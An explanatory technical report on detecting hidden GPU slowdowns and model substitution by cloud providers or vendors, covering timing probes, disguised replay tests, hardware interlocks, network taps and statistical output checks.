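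A provider can add network delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light, which is how Alpay and Alpay could place a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. When the challenger measures computation speed, it subtracts an allowance for network delay, and an allowance that is too large gives the provider time to hide a slowdown. If the challenger allows 25 milliseconds and the provider needs only 5, the provider gains 20. That is 4% of a half-second check, enough to hide a noticeable slowdown, but only 0.4% of a five-second one. Longer checks therefore reduce the effect of errors in the allowance, but they also make it easier for the provider to use a GPU elsewhere. Running the verifier in an enclave on the same machine, as SAGE does, avoids this trade-off, but the customer then has to trust the enclave and its clock.

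### Probes that the chip can recognise

All these calculations assume that the GPU treats a probe like any other work. Firmware that recognised probes could run them at full speed and slow only the customer's job. If it recognised nine out of ten, 60 probes would have only a 26% chance of detecting the GPU that is slow 5% of the time, and if it recognised all of them, no number of probes would detect the slowdown.

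Most of these probes would be easy to recognise. The hash puzzle resembles Ethereum mining, which NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate cards could already detect. AI programs have little need to square enormous integers, or to run SAGE's mixture of shifts and additions on every multiprocessor at once. The matrix puzzle is the hardest to recognise, especially if its matrices match those in large models, as Monfared and colleagues recommend. But it only multiplies and hashes, whereas activity during training varies in a pattern that Gargiulo and Kulp could identify from the power cable alone.

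The firmware may not have to recognise probes to evade them, because a rule that slows only large training runs would leave everything else, including the probes, at full speed. Customers also have to pause their own job before most of these probes, since their job would delay the answer just as someone else's would, and the firmware could respond to the pause by ending the slowdown. If Ma and Forzani's slowest cache throttle could switch off as quickly as it switches on, it would lengthen SAGE's check by about 0.01% at most, well within the check's normal variation of 0.18%.

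A provider could do something similar without the vendor's help by watching for messages from the challenger and giving the GPU its full power until the answer has gone out. A customer can make this harder by sending challenges over the same encrypted connection as the job's data.

Probes are still useful for detecting slowdowns that don't depend on what the GPU is running, such as a low power cap or another customer on the same chip. To catch a selective slowdown, the probe has to look like the job. A customer could save the inputs to a few minutes of training, repeat exactly that stretch at random times and time it from outside the chip. The firmware would have no obvious way to tell the repeat from the original. Nobody has published the correct time for that stretch, so the customer would have to compare its time with those for the same work on other days or other GPUs.

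## Detecting a selective slowdown by comparison

If a customer replays the same stretch of training several times, the run times will vary even if nobody interferes. One replay might take 5% longer than another because the data centre was warmer that day, another customer was filling the network, or the provider assigned a slightly worse chip. The customer has to know how large this normal variation is before treating a slow run as evidence of deliberate slowing.

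### How much identical GPUs differ

GPUs of the same model can differ noticeably in speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of more than 90% of the GPUs in each of five American clusters, which produced over 18,800 hours of data. The slowest GPUs took 1.5 times as long as the median one to multiply the same matrices.

Part of the difference comes from manufacturing. The researchers compared two NVIDIA V100s running the same multiplication, both at 44°C. Each GPU raised its clock speed until it reached its 300-watt power limit, then backed off. One settled at about 1,440 MHz. The other needed more power at any given clock speed, so it settled at 1,327 MHz and ran about 8% slower.

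Three later studies timed matrix multiplication on newer GPUs. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centres. *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers* (Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele, 2026) tested the GPUs assigned to each of its jobs on two American supercomputers, Perlmutter and Frontier. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests every two weeks on the clusters of a German computing centre.

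| Study | GPU | Spread on one GPU, repeated | Spread between GPUs of one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinha and colleagues | NVIDIA V100 (Summit cluster) | 0.12% | 8% |
| Sinha and colleagues | AMD MI60 | 6.06% | 7% |
| Golden and colleagues | Several NVIDIA generations | 0.98–6.46% | 1.64–14.04% |
| Wei and colleagues | NVIDIA A100 | 2.5% | 5–12%, or up to 28% with outliers |
| Wei and colleagues | AMD MI250X | Up to 12% | Up to 15%, or 16% with outliers |
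| Ujeniya and colleagues | NVIDIA A100 | Under 1% | Under 5% |

The researchers define spread in different ways, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But on NVIDIA's chips, one GPU generally varies much less from run to run than GPUs of the same model differ from each other. The differences between devices also last. *GEM* (2026) reports measurements on Amazon, AMD and NVIDIA accelerators in which the slowest device stayed the slowest however many requests it processed at once. A customer looking for a small slowdown should therefore compare runs on the same physical chip.

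A slowdown in memory would be much easier to detect than an equally large one in arithmetic. Ujeniya and colleagues found that a memory bandwidth test varied by less than 0.05% on several NVIDIA models, because it never pushed the GPUs to their power limit.

Large jobs vary more because their GPUs must exchange data. When Wei and colleagues trained a language model with 20 billion parameters on 64 of Perlmutter's servers, the slowest runs took about 1.4 times as long as the fastest. The number of slow GPUs in a job was almost unrelated to its running time. Most of the variation came from communication, and a few neighbours with heavy network traffic seemed to account for much of it. One scientific program ran at least 7% slower whenever a particular group of users occupied more than 300 servers.

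Comparing one cloud with another is just as uncertain. NVIDIA writes in *NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud* that it routinely sees training run 8% to 12% slower on partners' clusters than on its own reference systems with identical hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Seeking the Holy Grail* (2026) reports a similar finding from tests by the company Silicon Data and attributes it to the system around the GPU rather than the GPU itself. A customer who finds one cloud 10% slower than another may therefore be seeing only the effect of poor configuration.

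### Wehe's disguised replays

Researchers faced a similar problem when studying whether internet providers follow net neutrality, the principle that a provider should give all traffic equal service. A slow video could mean that the provider is throttling video or that the phone has poor reception. The phone app Wehe distinguishes these causes by sending the same traffic twice, once disguised so that the provider can't recognise it.

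Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2019) describe the Wehe app's method in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*. They recorded the traffic of services such as YouTube, Netflix and Skype. The app replays a recording between the user's phone and Wehe's server, so equipment that inspects the traffic should identify it as the real service. The app also sends a version with every bit inverted. This keeps the packets' sizes and timing but removes the text that the equipment uses to identify the service. Random data would have worked less well because it sometimes triggered different treatment itself.

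Wehe sends the two versions one after the other, in random order, and takes at least 100 speed readings from each. It then applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. It reports different treatment only if the gap is statistically significant, the result holds up when the test is repeated on random subsets of the readings, and the average speeds differ by at least 10%. A positive result must also recur in a second pair of replays.

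Between January 2018 and January 2019, 126,249 users ran more than a million tests. Li and colleagues had enough data to judge 144 internet providers and found 30, in seven countries, that throttled at least one service to a fixed speed. The most common limit was 1.5 megabits per second. To check the method, the researchers bought SIM cards from the four largest American mobile carriers and ran the tests themselves. Every case of throttling they found this way also appeared in the users' data.

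Pooling the tests also let them check the carriers' explanations. If carriers throttled video to relieve congestion, they should have throttled it more during busy hours. Of 71 provider-service pairs tested both day and night, 60 showed no effect of the time of day. Most of the others had too few tests or showed less throttling at busy times.

The users' tests showed that Skype video was throttled on Sprint's network until the autumn of 2018, and the researchers' own tests in 2019 found that Sprint was still throttling particular video services. Sprint denied singling out Skype or any other service. In one month, Sprint slowed only 4.8% of the YouTube replays, too few to change the average speed much. But the slowed replays clustered at 2 megabits per second, and the disguised replays showed no such cluster.

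Wehe can miss throttling. If a carrier selects traffic to slow by its internet address or pattern, it will treat both replays alike. Sometimes the carrier's equipment also fails to recognise the undisguised replay as the service it came from, so both replays run at full speed. A short test can also end before throttling starts. T-Mobile let the first 7 megabytes of a Netflix stream through at up to 20 megabits per second before limiting it to 1.5.

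### The same test on a GPU

To test a GPU, the customer would run the same operations twice on the same chip, once in a recognisable form and once with the identifying features removed. A rule that slows only the recognisable version would make the two run times differ. This test would have quickly exposed NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate cards, which slowed Ethereum mining but not the mining of a rival coin. Nobody appears to have published a test like this on AI accelerators.

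How well the disguise works depends on what the rule looks for:

| What the rule looks for | Possible disguise | Effect on the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer's account | Rent through another company | None, but the provider may assign a different chip |
| Names of programs and files | Rename them | None |
| The model's weights | Reorder the units within each layer | Only tiny differences in rounding |
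| Sizes and order of GPU commands | Pad the matrices, or split and merge commands | Some extra work |
| The power pattern of training | Mix in other computations | Possibly a large slowdown |
| A long running time | Save and restart the job often | Time lost at each restart |

Names are the easiest features to test, because a customer can start the same program under two names without changing any calculation. Weights are harder to disguise, but shuffling the units within each layer, along with their connections, leaves a model's answers practically unchanged. Replacing the weights with random numbers would be a worse choice, because a GPU's power draw depends partly on the numbers it processes. The replacement could change the clock speed and create a gap in running time unrelated to any hidden rule.

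Testing for a rule based on the customer's account is awkward because the provider decides which chip each account gets. On GPUs that support attestation, the customer can use the identity key to check whether two accounts received the same chip. If they didn't, the customer can rent several chips under each account and compare the averages, though this requires a larger test.

Li and colleagues also scrambled parts of the traffic to find the exact content that triggered throttling. A GPU customer could similarly remove one feature of a workload at a time. If renaming the program closes the gap, the customer learns both that a slowdown rule exists and that it depends on the program's name.

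The test alone wouldn't show who wrote the rule. Internet researchers had the same difficulty, and the Internet Society describes an extension called WeHeY that adds evidence about where on the route the slowdown occurs. A GPU customer could repeat the test at another provider that uses the same chip and firmware. A gap at both providers would suggest that the vendor wrote the rule, while a gap at only one would suggest that provider did.

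### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs depends on how much their times vary and how small a slowdown the customer wants to detect. Let σ be the standard deviation of the run times and δ the slowdown, both as percentages of the normal time. Each version of the job then needs about

*n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²

runs. The values *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the normal distribution and set the risks of the two possible mistakes. With *z*₁ = 1.96, the test reports a difference that isn't there 5% of the time (its significance level). With *z*₂ = 0.84, it detects a real slowdown of size δ 80% of the time (its power).

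If σ is 5%, detecting a 2% slowdown takes 2 × 5² × 2.8² / 2², or about 98 runs of each version. At five minutes a run, all 196 would take a little over 16 hours. Halving the slowdown quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a 1% slowdown would take about 392 of each version. A 10% slowdown needs only about four of each, but with so few runs the customer's estimate of σ is unreliable, and the usual correction for small samples raises the number to about six.

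Jobs on a single GPU usually vary less than this. Sinha and colleagues measure spread as the distance between the whiskers of a box plot, which is about 5.4 standard deviations if the times follow a normal distribution. Even the 6.06% spread on AMD's MI60 would then be a standard deviation of about 1.1%. With that much variation, a customer could detect a 2% slowdown with about five runs of each version, not counting the correction for small samples.

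The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but neighbouring training steps are not, because they run on the same machines and often through the same congestion. In a training job on more than 64,000 GPUs at Meta, Golden and colleagues found that the middle 90% of steps took between 17.6 and 21.6 seconds. If those times were roughly normal, σ would be about 6.3%, and 156 independent steps of each version would be enough to detect a 2% slowdown. The job completes 156 steps in under an hour, but consecutive steps contain much less information than the same number of separate runs. The customer should therefore switch between versions many times and count each uninterrupted stretch as one run.

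Random order also helps. If the customer ran every disguised job in the morning and every recognisable one in the afternoon, a warmer afternoon would look like a selective slowdown. Running the two versions in adjacent pairs, and tossing a coin to decide which goes first, removes most of this effect. Pairing can also save time. For example, if the times within a pair have a correlation of 0.8, the customer needs about 20 pairs instead of 98 to detect the 2% slowdown.

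One run can still affect the next. A hot job leaves the chip warm, and firmware that recognised its target might keep the GPU slow for the next hour, even for disguised jobs, which would shrink or remove the gap between disguised and undisguised jobs. Li and colleagues worried that networks might behave this way but found no evidence of it. A GPU customer could repeat part of the test with long breaks between runs.

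An average can hide a slowdown that affects few runs. If a rule made one run in twenty take 20% longer, the average run time would rise by only 1%. The customer should look at the whole distribution, as Wehe does, and check whether the slow runs cluster around one speed.

### The iPhone slowdown

In 2017, outsiders detected Apple's undisclosed slowdown of iPhones by looking at a distribution of this kind. John Poole's company, Primate Labs, makes Geekbench, a popular program that scores a device's speed. According to slides Poole presented to a Canadian parliamentary committee, users complained of slow iPhones in September, but the problem had no obvious cause and couldn't be reproduced. In December, a Reddit user suggested replacing the battery, claiming that Apple was slowing phones with worn batteries and that a new battery restored full speed.

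Poole could check this because many Geekbench users share their scores in the company's public database, which receives between 0.4 and 1.1 million results a month. He plotted the iPhone 6s scores separately for three versions of Apple's operating system, iOS. With iOS 10.2, the great majority of phones scored about the same, according to MacRumors' *Geekbench Results Visualize Possible Link Between iPhone Slowdowns and Degraded Batteries* (2017). With iOS 10.2.1, which Apple released in January 2017, most phones still scored near the average, but several smaller peaks had appeared at lower scores.

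Batteries wear out gradually, so wear alone is unlikely to cause a sudden change between two versions of iOS. HotHardware's *Geekbench Dev Confirms Apple Throttles Performance On iPhones With Older Batteries* quotes Poole as calling the change "too abrupt to be just a function of battery condition". The separate peaks also suggest that software was limiting the phones to a few fixed speeds, because wear alone should have spread the scores more evenly.

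Apple soon confirmed that it had added the feature. In a statement reproduced by iFixit, it explained that an old battery may fail to supply short bursts of power, which can make the phone shut down without warning. The software smoothed out those bursts on the iPhone 6, 6s and SE, and iOS 11.2 extended the feature to the iPhone 7. Apple's reason may well have been genuine, but owners who didn't know about the feature couldn't choose a new battery over a slower phone.

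A single owner could probably not have worked this out from one low score. Poole had scores from a huge number of phones of the same model, each labelled with its iOS version, and many were from before the change. Apple's software also slowed Geekbench along with everything else. If it had left benchmarks at full speed, his plots would not have shown the slowdown.

AI accelerators have no public database of comparable size, but the operator of a large cluster can build a private one. Ujeniya and colleagues run identical compiled benchmarks on every server and record the state of the server's software each time. They have speed distributions for hundreds of GPUs, including 304 A100s. If a firmware update slowed a tenth of those GPUs by 10%, the distribution would show a clear second peak. An update that slowed only one customer's jobs would not show up in these measurements unless it also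 slowed the benchmarks.

### What the GPU reports about itself

When a run is slow, the customer will probably look at the GPU's own readings. Clock speed is more useful than utilisation, which can stay at 100% on a throttled chip. On three NVIDIA clusters, Sinha and colleagues found a correlation of −0.97 or stronger between clock speed and the time to multiply matrices (−1 would be a perfect straight line). They found no such correlation when training an image-recognition model on four GPUs at a time. Some of those GPUs ran at their full 1,530 MHz but progressed slowly and drew as little as 76 watts, perhaps because they were waiting for data or for other GPUs.

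Golden and colleagues collected NVIDIA's codes for the causes of clock changes while repeating a matrix multiplication 1,000 times, and 76% of the changes had the code for software thermal limits. The codes are a useful lead for an honest investigation, but NVIDIA's software assigns them, so they don't prove that the chip was hot. A customer should at least check that the temperature reading agrees.

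Power readings can be wrong even if nobody is hiding anything. Yang, Adamek and Armour tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs for *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) and found that the sensor on the A100 and H100 measures power for only about 25% of the running time. If a job's power rises and falls in step with the sensor, the reading can be far too high or too low. Sinha and colleagues also found GPUs on Summit that reported unusually low power but ran at normal speed. They couldn't explain this, and faulty readings are one possibility. A low power reading is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown unless the run time has changed too.

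Even correct readings can mislead when a customer combines data from several chips. Ujeniya and colleagues compared two servers with the same model of CPU. On each server, a higher clock speed went with better performance, but when they combined the data, the relationship appeared to reverse. The servers differed in their typical clock speed and performance, and these differences outweighed the changes within each server. It is safer to compare a chip's readings with its own history.

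The timing of a reading also matters. The overheating GPU that matt.sh describes began at full power and lost about three quarters of its clock speed within ten seconds. A five-second check would have found nothing wrong, and an average over an hour would have hidden when the drop happened. The customer should keep readings from the whole run and match them to the run's progress.

A customer who suspects the vendor can't trust any of these readings on their own, since the vendor's firmware supplies them. But the customer can check them against job times measured by a clock outside the chip. If a job that consists almost entirely of arithmetic takes 11% longer, the GPU's clock speed has probably fallen by about 10%. If the firmware reports an unchanged clock speed, the reading may be wrong, or the delay may have come from elsewhere. The same mismatch would be normal for a job that waits for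 memory or the network.

### When the comparison breaks down

A disguise that adds work will slow the job on any machine, so the customer has to measure that slowdown separately. Suppose the original job takes 100 seconds and the disguised one takes 103 on a GPU the customer owns. On the rented GPU, the disguised job takes 105 seconds. If the disguise adds the same proportion of time on both machines, the original should take about 102 seconds on the rented one. If it takes 110, something has slowed the recognisable version by about 8%.

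The correction is less reliable when the disguise itself slows training more. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training so much that a small error in estimating their effect could hide a 5% selective slowdown or suggest one that isn't there. The customer's own GPU also runs the vendor's firmware. If that firmware slowed recognisable training everywhere, it would slow the original job on both machines, and the slowdown would cancel out in the comparison. The correction can therefore reveal a slowdown introduced by the provider, but not necessarily one introduced by the vendor.

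A rule that still recognises the disguised workload will also slow both versions, so finding no gap is much weaker evidence than finding one. The customer can only conclude that removing those particular features made no difference that the test could detect. Ruling out a slowdown triggered by the power pattern of training would require a disguise that hides the pattern without changing much of the work, and nobody has demonstrated one.

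If a provider slows every job by 10%, the two versions will also match. The customer then needs a reference from outside that cloud. One option is NVIDIA's figures for its own reference systems. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, planned to give heavy weight to whether a provider can match them. These figures can help a customer check a provider, but they are less useful if the customer suspects NVIDIA, which produced them.

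Records from before a firmware update are a more independent reference, as long as the customer kept the same compiled program and noted the other software on the machine. A GPU that still runs the old firmware is better still, because both versions can run on the same day. But if the vendor has limited every chip since it went on sale, there's no faster period or unaffected GPU to compare with, and customers will mistake the limited speed for the chip's normal speed.

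## Checking a provider's computation from outside the accelerator

An inspector who doesn't trust an accelerator can record what enters and leaves it, then check on other hardware that the output follows from the input. This doesn't rely on the chip's own readings or require anyone to read its firmware. Researchers designed the hardware for it mostly for international AI agreements, under which rival governments would check each other's data centres, but an auditor could use much of it to check a cloud provider.

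### A second processor beside the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) in *Part II* of a three-part report. A small "guarantee processor" with an open design would sit next to the accelerator and check its work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. It would then sign a certificate that the work had complied, so details of the work wouldn't have to leave the machine.

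A secure enclosure around both parts protects them from tampering. For checks on past work, the enclosure only needs to leave evidence if someone opens it. One option is to derive the processor's secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Cutting through the mesh would change the key, so the processor could no longer sign valid certificates.

The guarantee processor also needs data that the accelerator can't fake. Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock, a component through which everything entering or leaving the accelerator must pass. The interlock treats the accelerator as a black box. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it, which lets the guarantee processor track which chips are working together.

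The closer the interlock sits to the chip, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own. The figure falls to 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the slower connection to the rest of the server. The easiest place for an interlock is therefore the network card, which some operators already replace with their own. But a network card handles traffic between servers, so it would miss most of what GPUs in the same server send each other over NVLink.

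The guarantee processor could check the arithmetic by recomputing a random part of each result. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about half a percent as much computing power as the accelerator, enough to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 multiprocessors.

### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne's worked example counts all the arithmetic operations that went into an AI model, even when thousands of accelerators contributed:

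1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on to clear its memory. Each interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. Each interlock counts the operations on its own accelerator, using the chip's performance counters, the programs sent to it or its power draw.
3. Before an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock sends a list of every count it knows.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own list. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher count.

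The interlocks need a list because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of 3,000. The list for a million accelerators takes up only about 30 MB.

An operator could still try to cheat by stopping at the limit, exporting the partly trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or make the operator wait, perhaps three months, before using it.

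The count is meant to limit training, but it could also help a customer who suspects a slowdown. If the interlock signed its count every hour, the customer could see, for example, that eight GPUs had done 20% less work in the second hour than in the first. Like a signed count of busy cycles, the interlock's count wouldn't show who was at fault, and it would still depend on the vendor if the interlock took it from the chip's performance counters.

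### Network taps and recomputed samples

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, leaves the accelerators as they are and watches the network around them. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It divides a data centre into groups of accelerators, and each group can communicate with the outside only through monitored links. When the accelerators are running a finished language model, a group can be as small as a few hundred of them, and the links carry the prompts and the answers. The system works like this:

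1. A fibre splitter copies the traffic to a network tap, a simple device that computes a hash of each group of packets. Only the hashes go to the inspector.
2. A second splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever the tap sends out. The operator recomputes the hashes to make sure the tap isn't leaking anything else.
3. The operator stores the traffic and keeps a manifest of which hashes belong to which request.
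4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching traffic into an auditing environment inside the data centre.
5. The auditing environment contains three small, isolated clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each repeats the computation, and a verdict leaves only if all three agree.

The hashes commit the operator to a record before anyone knows which parts the inspector will pick. By the same sampling formula used for timing probes, 3,000 clean checks would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of workloads broke the rules, however large the data centre.

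Training is harder to monitor than inference because the GPUs in a training run exchange far more data with each other than they send outside, so the monitored boundary might have to surround the whole cluster. An operator might also bypass the taps by sending data through radio signals or the power lines, so Cankaya adds filters and jammers. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) also notes that encrypted traffic is difficult to analyse and that recomputation doesn't suit models that keep learning while in use.

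### What exists in late 2026

Neither system appears to exist as a whole. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power draw at high resolution, but it is far from being an interlock. They wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that if chip makers built it into their products, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of that work to displace the old ones in leading AI development. If the work began now, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Retrofitting existing machines would be quicker, but the retrofitted machines would be easier to tamper with.

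More of the parts for the MIRI design already exist. Stock exchanges and telecoms companies use network taps, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. Cankaya has shown that software can exactly reproduce the output of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, including its rounding errors. But the full arrangement of taps and mutually distrusting processors still needs engineering tests. Researchers had used a programmable switch to make a filter that removes hidden signals from network packets, but nobody had yet built this important component in fixed circuits.

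### Tests for a substituted model

Some checks need no added hardware, because when a provider saves GPU time by substituting another model, the answers can show signs of the substitution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from a provider with answers from a trusted copy of the model. They use 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. For two answers to the same prompt, *k* is the number of positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test then calculates

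*D* = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)]

where *a* and *a*′ are answers from the trusted copy, *b* and *b*′ are from the provider, and E means the average. If both serve the same model, answers from different sources should match as often as answers from the same source, and *D* should be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta released. Some differed more than an entirely different model would have. A mistake in setting up a model can also change its answers, so these differences don't prove dishonesty.

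In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tried to defeat such tests, focusing on quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers more coarsely to save memory and computing time. Classifiers trained to distinguish quantised models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test caught quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but no better than chance when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantised model.

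Cai and colleagues got a much clearer signal from log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token. But four of the eleven providers they listed in March 2025 didn't supply log probabilities. They found that running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) was the most robust option. On an H100, this reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one.

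Two tests from 2026 are designed to catch a provider that substitutes another model only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each of the provider's answers is under that model. Honest providers use different settings, which make all their answers somewhat more or less probable. The test first adjusts for this shift, then counts the answers that still stand out. On one set of prompts, it raised an alarm if more than seven answers in 200 stood out.

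Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the model for random numbers. Language models are bad at producing these, and each is biased in its own way, for example towards certain digits. These biases often make it possible to identify a substituted model and estimate the share of requests sent to it, typically to within four percentage points.

| Test | What the tester needs besides the answers | What the provider does | Cases caught | False alarms | Size and cost |
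| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the genuine model | Quantises or watermarks the model | 77% (median) | 5% | 250 answers, under $1 |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | Sends 10% of requests to another model | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | Up to 6.9% | 200 answers, under $0.16 plus 2–8 minutes on a GPU |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers from the genuine model | Sends 30% of requests to another model | 85% on average | 1.7% | 80 answers |

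The last row leaves out 54 of the 272 model pairs because they were too hard to tell apart. Mei and colleagues' test almost never detected one version of the previous Qwen model in long answers. It also isn't meant to catch quantisation, since they counted some quantised versions as legitimate when setting the alarm threshold. A customer who paid for the full-precision model may not consider those versions legitimate.

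Zhang and colleagues also compared real providers that claimed to serve the same open model, and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. The test is so sensitive that a detectable difference alone is not enough to accuse a provider of fraud.

Some providers do substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. About 46% of the services failed an identity check, and one sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. According to the study, which also used Gao and colleagues' test, a pass doesn't certify that the provider is serving the right model.

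A provider can also run the right model but shorten its reasoning before it answers. Zhang and colleagues exclude this from their test because a provider that charges by the token gains nothing from it. A provider short of capacity might still benefit. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit for this without a reference model.

### Recomputing an answer despite rounding

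Recomputation provides stronger evidence than these statistical tests, but a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. A GPU rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The order depends partly on how many other requests the GPU is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt with all deliberate randomness turned off.

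Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, allows for this noise. To choose each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the highest total wins. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same random numbers and should nearly always choose the same token. In the tests, they did so more than 98% of the time. When they disagree, the checker calculates

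δ = (*s*_c + *T**g*_c) − (*s*_p + *T**g*_p)

Here *s* is a token's score, *g* is its random number and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls the amount of randomness. The subscript c marks the checker's choice and p the provider's. When rounding alone makes the choices differ, the gap is usually small because the two candidates were almost tied. A different model produces larger gaps, which show up in the average over many tokens.

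Token-DiFR detected a model quantised to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers allowed for several types of GPU, the standard version missed the smallest changes in one model, though another way of combining the scores found them. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because a model can process finished text three to five times as fast as it can write it.

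The method also catches honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

The provider can instead send a fingerprint of the model's internal values with each answer. TOPLOC, an earlier method, uses the 128 largest values from the final layer. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC misses quantisation with its single threshold for all models, but did well when they fitted a threshold to each case. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the values with a random projection. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and, in the hardest comparison, needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

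Valid fingerprints don't prove that the right model wrote the answer. A provider could write it with a model that needs less compute, then run the finished text through the right model to produce the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating would save nothing, because the provider would have to run the right model anyway, but by their own figures that run would take only a third to a fifth of the usual time. Token-DiFR would probably catch this, because the tokens wouldn't match those the right model would sample with the shared seed.

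All these methods require the model's weights. Customers can check open models even without the provider's help, by requesting answers with the randomness turned off. For a closed model, someone with access to the weights must do the check, for example in Cankaya's auditing environment. Cankaya aims for an exact match there, which requires a record of the hardware, weights and software, how the work was divided among GPUs, and how many requests the GPUs processed together (the batch size). Of these, only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment.

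A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider show that it ran a specific model without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for each token. Cankaya points out that a single proof can cover a finished text of about 2,000 tokens, and that this proof takes 803 seconds on one A100.

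### Correct answers that arrive late

A job that a provider has deliberately slowed passes all these output checks. But recomputing the answer shows how much work it required, which helps if somebody also recorded how long the original job took.

Suppose a network tap shows a request entering a group of GPUs and its 1,000-token answer leaving 40 seconds later. The same request took 20 seconds last week. Recomputation confirms that the right model produced the answer, and both answers are equally long, so extra output doesn't explain the delay. The GPUs might have run at a lower clock speed or waited for the CPU.

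The records needed for exact recomputation could help narrow down the cause of the delay. If the GPUs processed 64 requests at once this week and 16 last week, the larger batch probably explains much of the delay. If one customer's requests always ended up in the largest batches, the customer would have good reason to complain. A second tap at the edge of the data centre would help too. If the request spent most of the 40 seconds between the two taps, the cause was probably the scheduler or the network rather than the GPUs.

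Cankaya's taps would be poor at measuring short delays, however. They don't send timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide stolen data in the last digits. Instead, the operator and the inspector each record when a hash arrives, and the operator's equipment may release hashes in batches or at random moments to block other leaks. If it released them once a second, nobody could detect a 50-millisecond delay to a single request, but a job that finished two hours late would still be obvious.

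Cankaya also suggests simulating how busy the hardware should be and comparing the result with the number of tokens the hardware produced. A shortfall could mean the GPUs were running slowly or doing undeclared work. But the simulation has to assume a normal speed for the chip, so it has the same weakness as any other comparison with the vendor's figures.

### Cost, secrets and trust in the added device

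The cost figures for the hardware designs are still targets. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Even zero-knowledge proofs could be practical if only a sample of requests had to be proved. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would take about 1,000 GPUs, if the compute needed for each proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has in tests so far.

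An auditing environment handles the provider's most valuable secrets, including its models and its customers' prompts. Even a pass-or-fail verdict can leak information, because the inspector's cluster could be programmed to report false disagreements with the others, each sending out one bit. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. Recording only the batch size also helps, because the auditor can then repeat one customer's request without seeing the others in the batch.

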